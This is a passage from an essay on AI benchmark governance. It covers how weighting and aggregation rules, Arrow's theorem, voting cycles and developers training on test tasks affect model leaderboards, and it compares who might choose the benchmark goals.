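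Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, avoids choosing a worldview and wants the World Values Benchmark to describe models without prescribing what they should be. Johnson developed the benchmark during an internship at Google Research, but Google only hosted the research. The benchmark puts questions from a large international survey to a model and compares the spread of its answers with the spread in each country. On whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. Anyone who wanted to use the benchmark as a target would first have to decide whose values a model should match.

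### Agreeing on a list is not enough

Suppose a citizens' assembly does agree on three benchmarks, for vaccine design, flood warnings and tutoring, and two models take them:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine design | 85 | 65 |
| Flood warnings | 60 | 80 |
| Tutoring | 70 | 75 |
| Average with equal weights | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| Average if vaccines count for half | 75.0 | 71.3 |

B wins if the three count equally, and A wins if vaccines count for half and the other two for a quarter each. If w is the weight on vaccines and the other two share the rest equally, the averages are

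A = 85w + 65(1 − w)

B = 65w + 77.5(1 − w)

and A leads whenever w is above about 38%. Everyone in the assembly could support the same list and still disagree about which model is better.

One could avoid weights by letting each benchmark vote. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. This lets them apply a famous theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. It implies that no rule for combining the tasks' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

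- No single task always decides the result.
- If every task ranks X above Y, so does the final ranking.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- The rule works for every possible set of rankings, with at least three tasks and three models.

In practice, only the third condition fails. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models are ranked on nine tasks. Their order is X, Y, Z on four tasks; Y, Z, X on three; and Z, X, Y on two. A model gets a win each time it beats another model on a task. X and Y tie for first place with 10 wins each, and Z has 7.

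A fourth model, W, is now added to the comparison. It ranks between Y and Z on the first four tasks, directly after Y on the next three, and last on the final two. The order of X, Y and Z stays the same on every task. But Y beats W on all nine tasks and X beats it on only six, so Y now has 19 wins and X has 16. Adding W has broken the tie between X and Y, even though W itself didn't win. (The paper prints the equivalent of 17 wins for X, but its rankings give 16, and Y wins either way.)

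Arrow's theorem doesn't cover benchmarks that average scores, so Zhang and Hardt tested those. They replaced some of the correct answers in a task with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order. This affects the average in the same way as giving the task less weight. They then used a program to search for the replacements that would change the final ranking most.

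Changing the task weights altered rankings much more easily on benchmarks whose tasks disagreed more about the models, with a correlation of 0.96. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six fairly different tests, was among the most easily altered. Even when no task could lose more than half of its weight, one model moved 45% of the maximum possible distance, or about 45 places among 100 models. These are worst cases, and a careless choice of weights would usually change the ranking less. But a list meant to serve a whole society will probably include very different goals, so its ranking will depend heavily on the weights.

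Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Beyond Arrow*, because the fourth condition is stricter than real benchmarks need. They do show that the problem occurs in practice. On a test of formal logic, they compared models by accuracy, speed and length of answer. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote has no winner. They found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects.

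The cycles disappear if the models can be arranged along a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. The line might run from small, fast models to large, accurate ones. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures examined, the rankings had this structure in all 57 subjects. Organisers can check for it before they publish a ranking, and publish only the separate scores if it is missing.

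The rule for combining scores also affects how easily a developer can cheat. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model at the top of a leaderboard. They assumed that training on a task puts the model first on it and changes nothing else. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks if the leaderboard averaged scores and 22 if it counted wins. On another benchmark, with 57 subjects, the medians were 16 and 44.5.

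Counting wins is therefore much safer against a developer who trains on the test. But it also let W break the tie between X and Y, so a developer might instead improve its position by entering extra models. An organiser could limit this by allowing each company only a few entries.

### Comparing the procedures

The table gives a rough judgement of each way of choosing targets.

| Who chooses | Expertise | Legitimacy | Speed | Resistance to capture by developers |
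|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | high on AI | low | fast | none |
| Funders and independent testers | high on testing | low | fairly fast | depends on who pays |
| Government agencies | varies by subject | high at home, lower abroad | moderate | moderate |
| Affected communities | high on needs, low on testing | high among those who took part | slow | good, until developers help write the tasks |
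| Citizens' assemblies | low at first | high | slow | good, if the experts are independent |

Developers' expertise is less of an advantage in choosing targets than it looks, because they can know how to build a model without knowing what a farmer needs. Speed matters more for some targets than for others. A test of cyberattacks may have to be ready within months, but a food-security project can spend a year on surveys and workshops because people will still want enough food in ten years.

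The hardest trade-off is between influence and independence. Aspen Digital plans to design its tasks with AI developers, which makes developers more likely to use them but also lets developers favour tasks that their next models can already do. A community that writes its tests alone avoids that risk, but may produce a benchmark that nobody trains for. A government can ease the trade-off by paying for results or, as the Genesis Mission does, by giving the work to its own laboratories.

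The work can be split among several groups. A public body or an assembly could choose the goals, specialists could write the tasks, and an organisation that takes no money from developers could keep the questions and run the tests. The proposed TELOS office would divide some of the work this way. Esposito and Zhang would keep the current questions secret but publish the procedures, so outsiders can check that the test is fair.

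Whoever chooses the weights should do so before seeing any scores. Once the results in the example are known, A's developer has an incentive to argue that vaccines should count for half, and B's developer has an incentive to argue for equal weights. The organisers should also publish the 38% figure, so that someone who would give vaccines 45% of the weight and someone who would give them 60% can agree that A is better without first agreeing on the weight.
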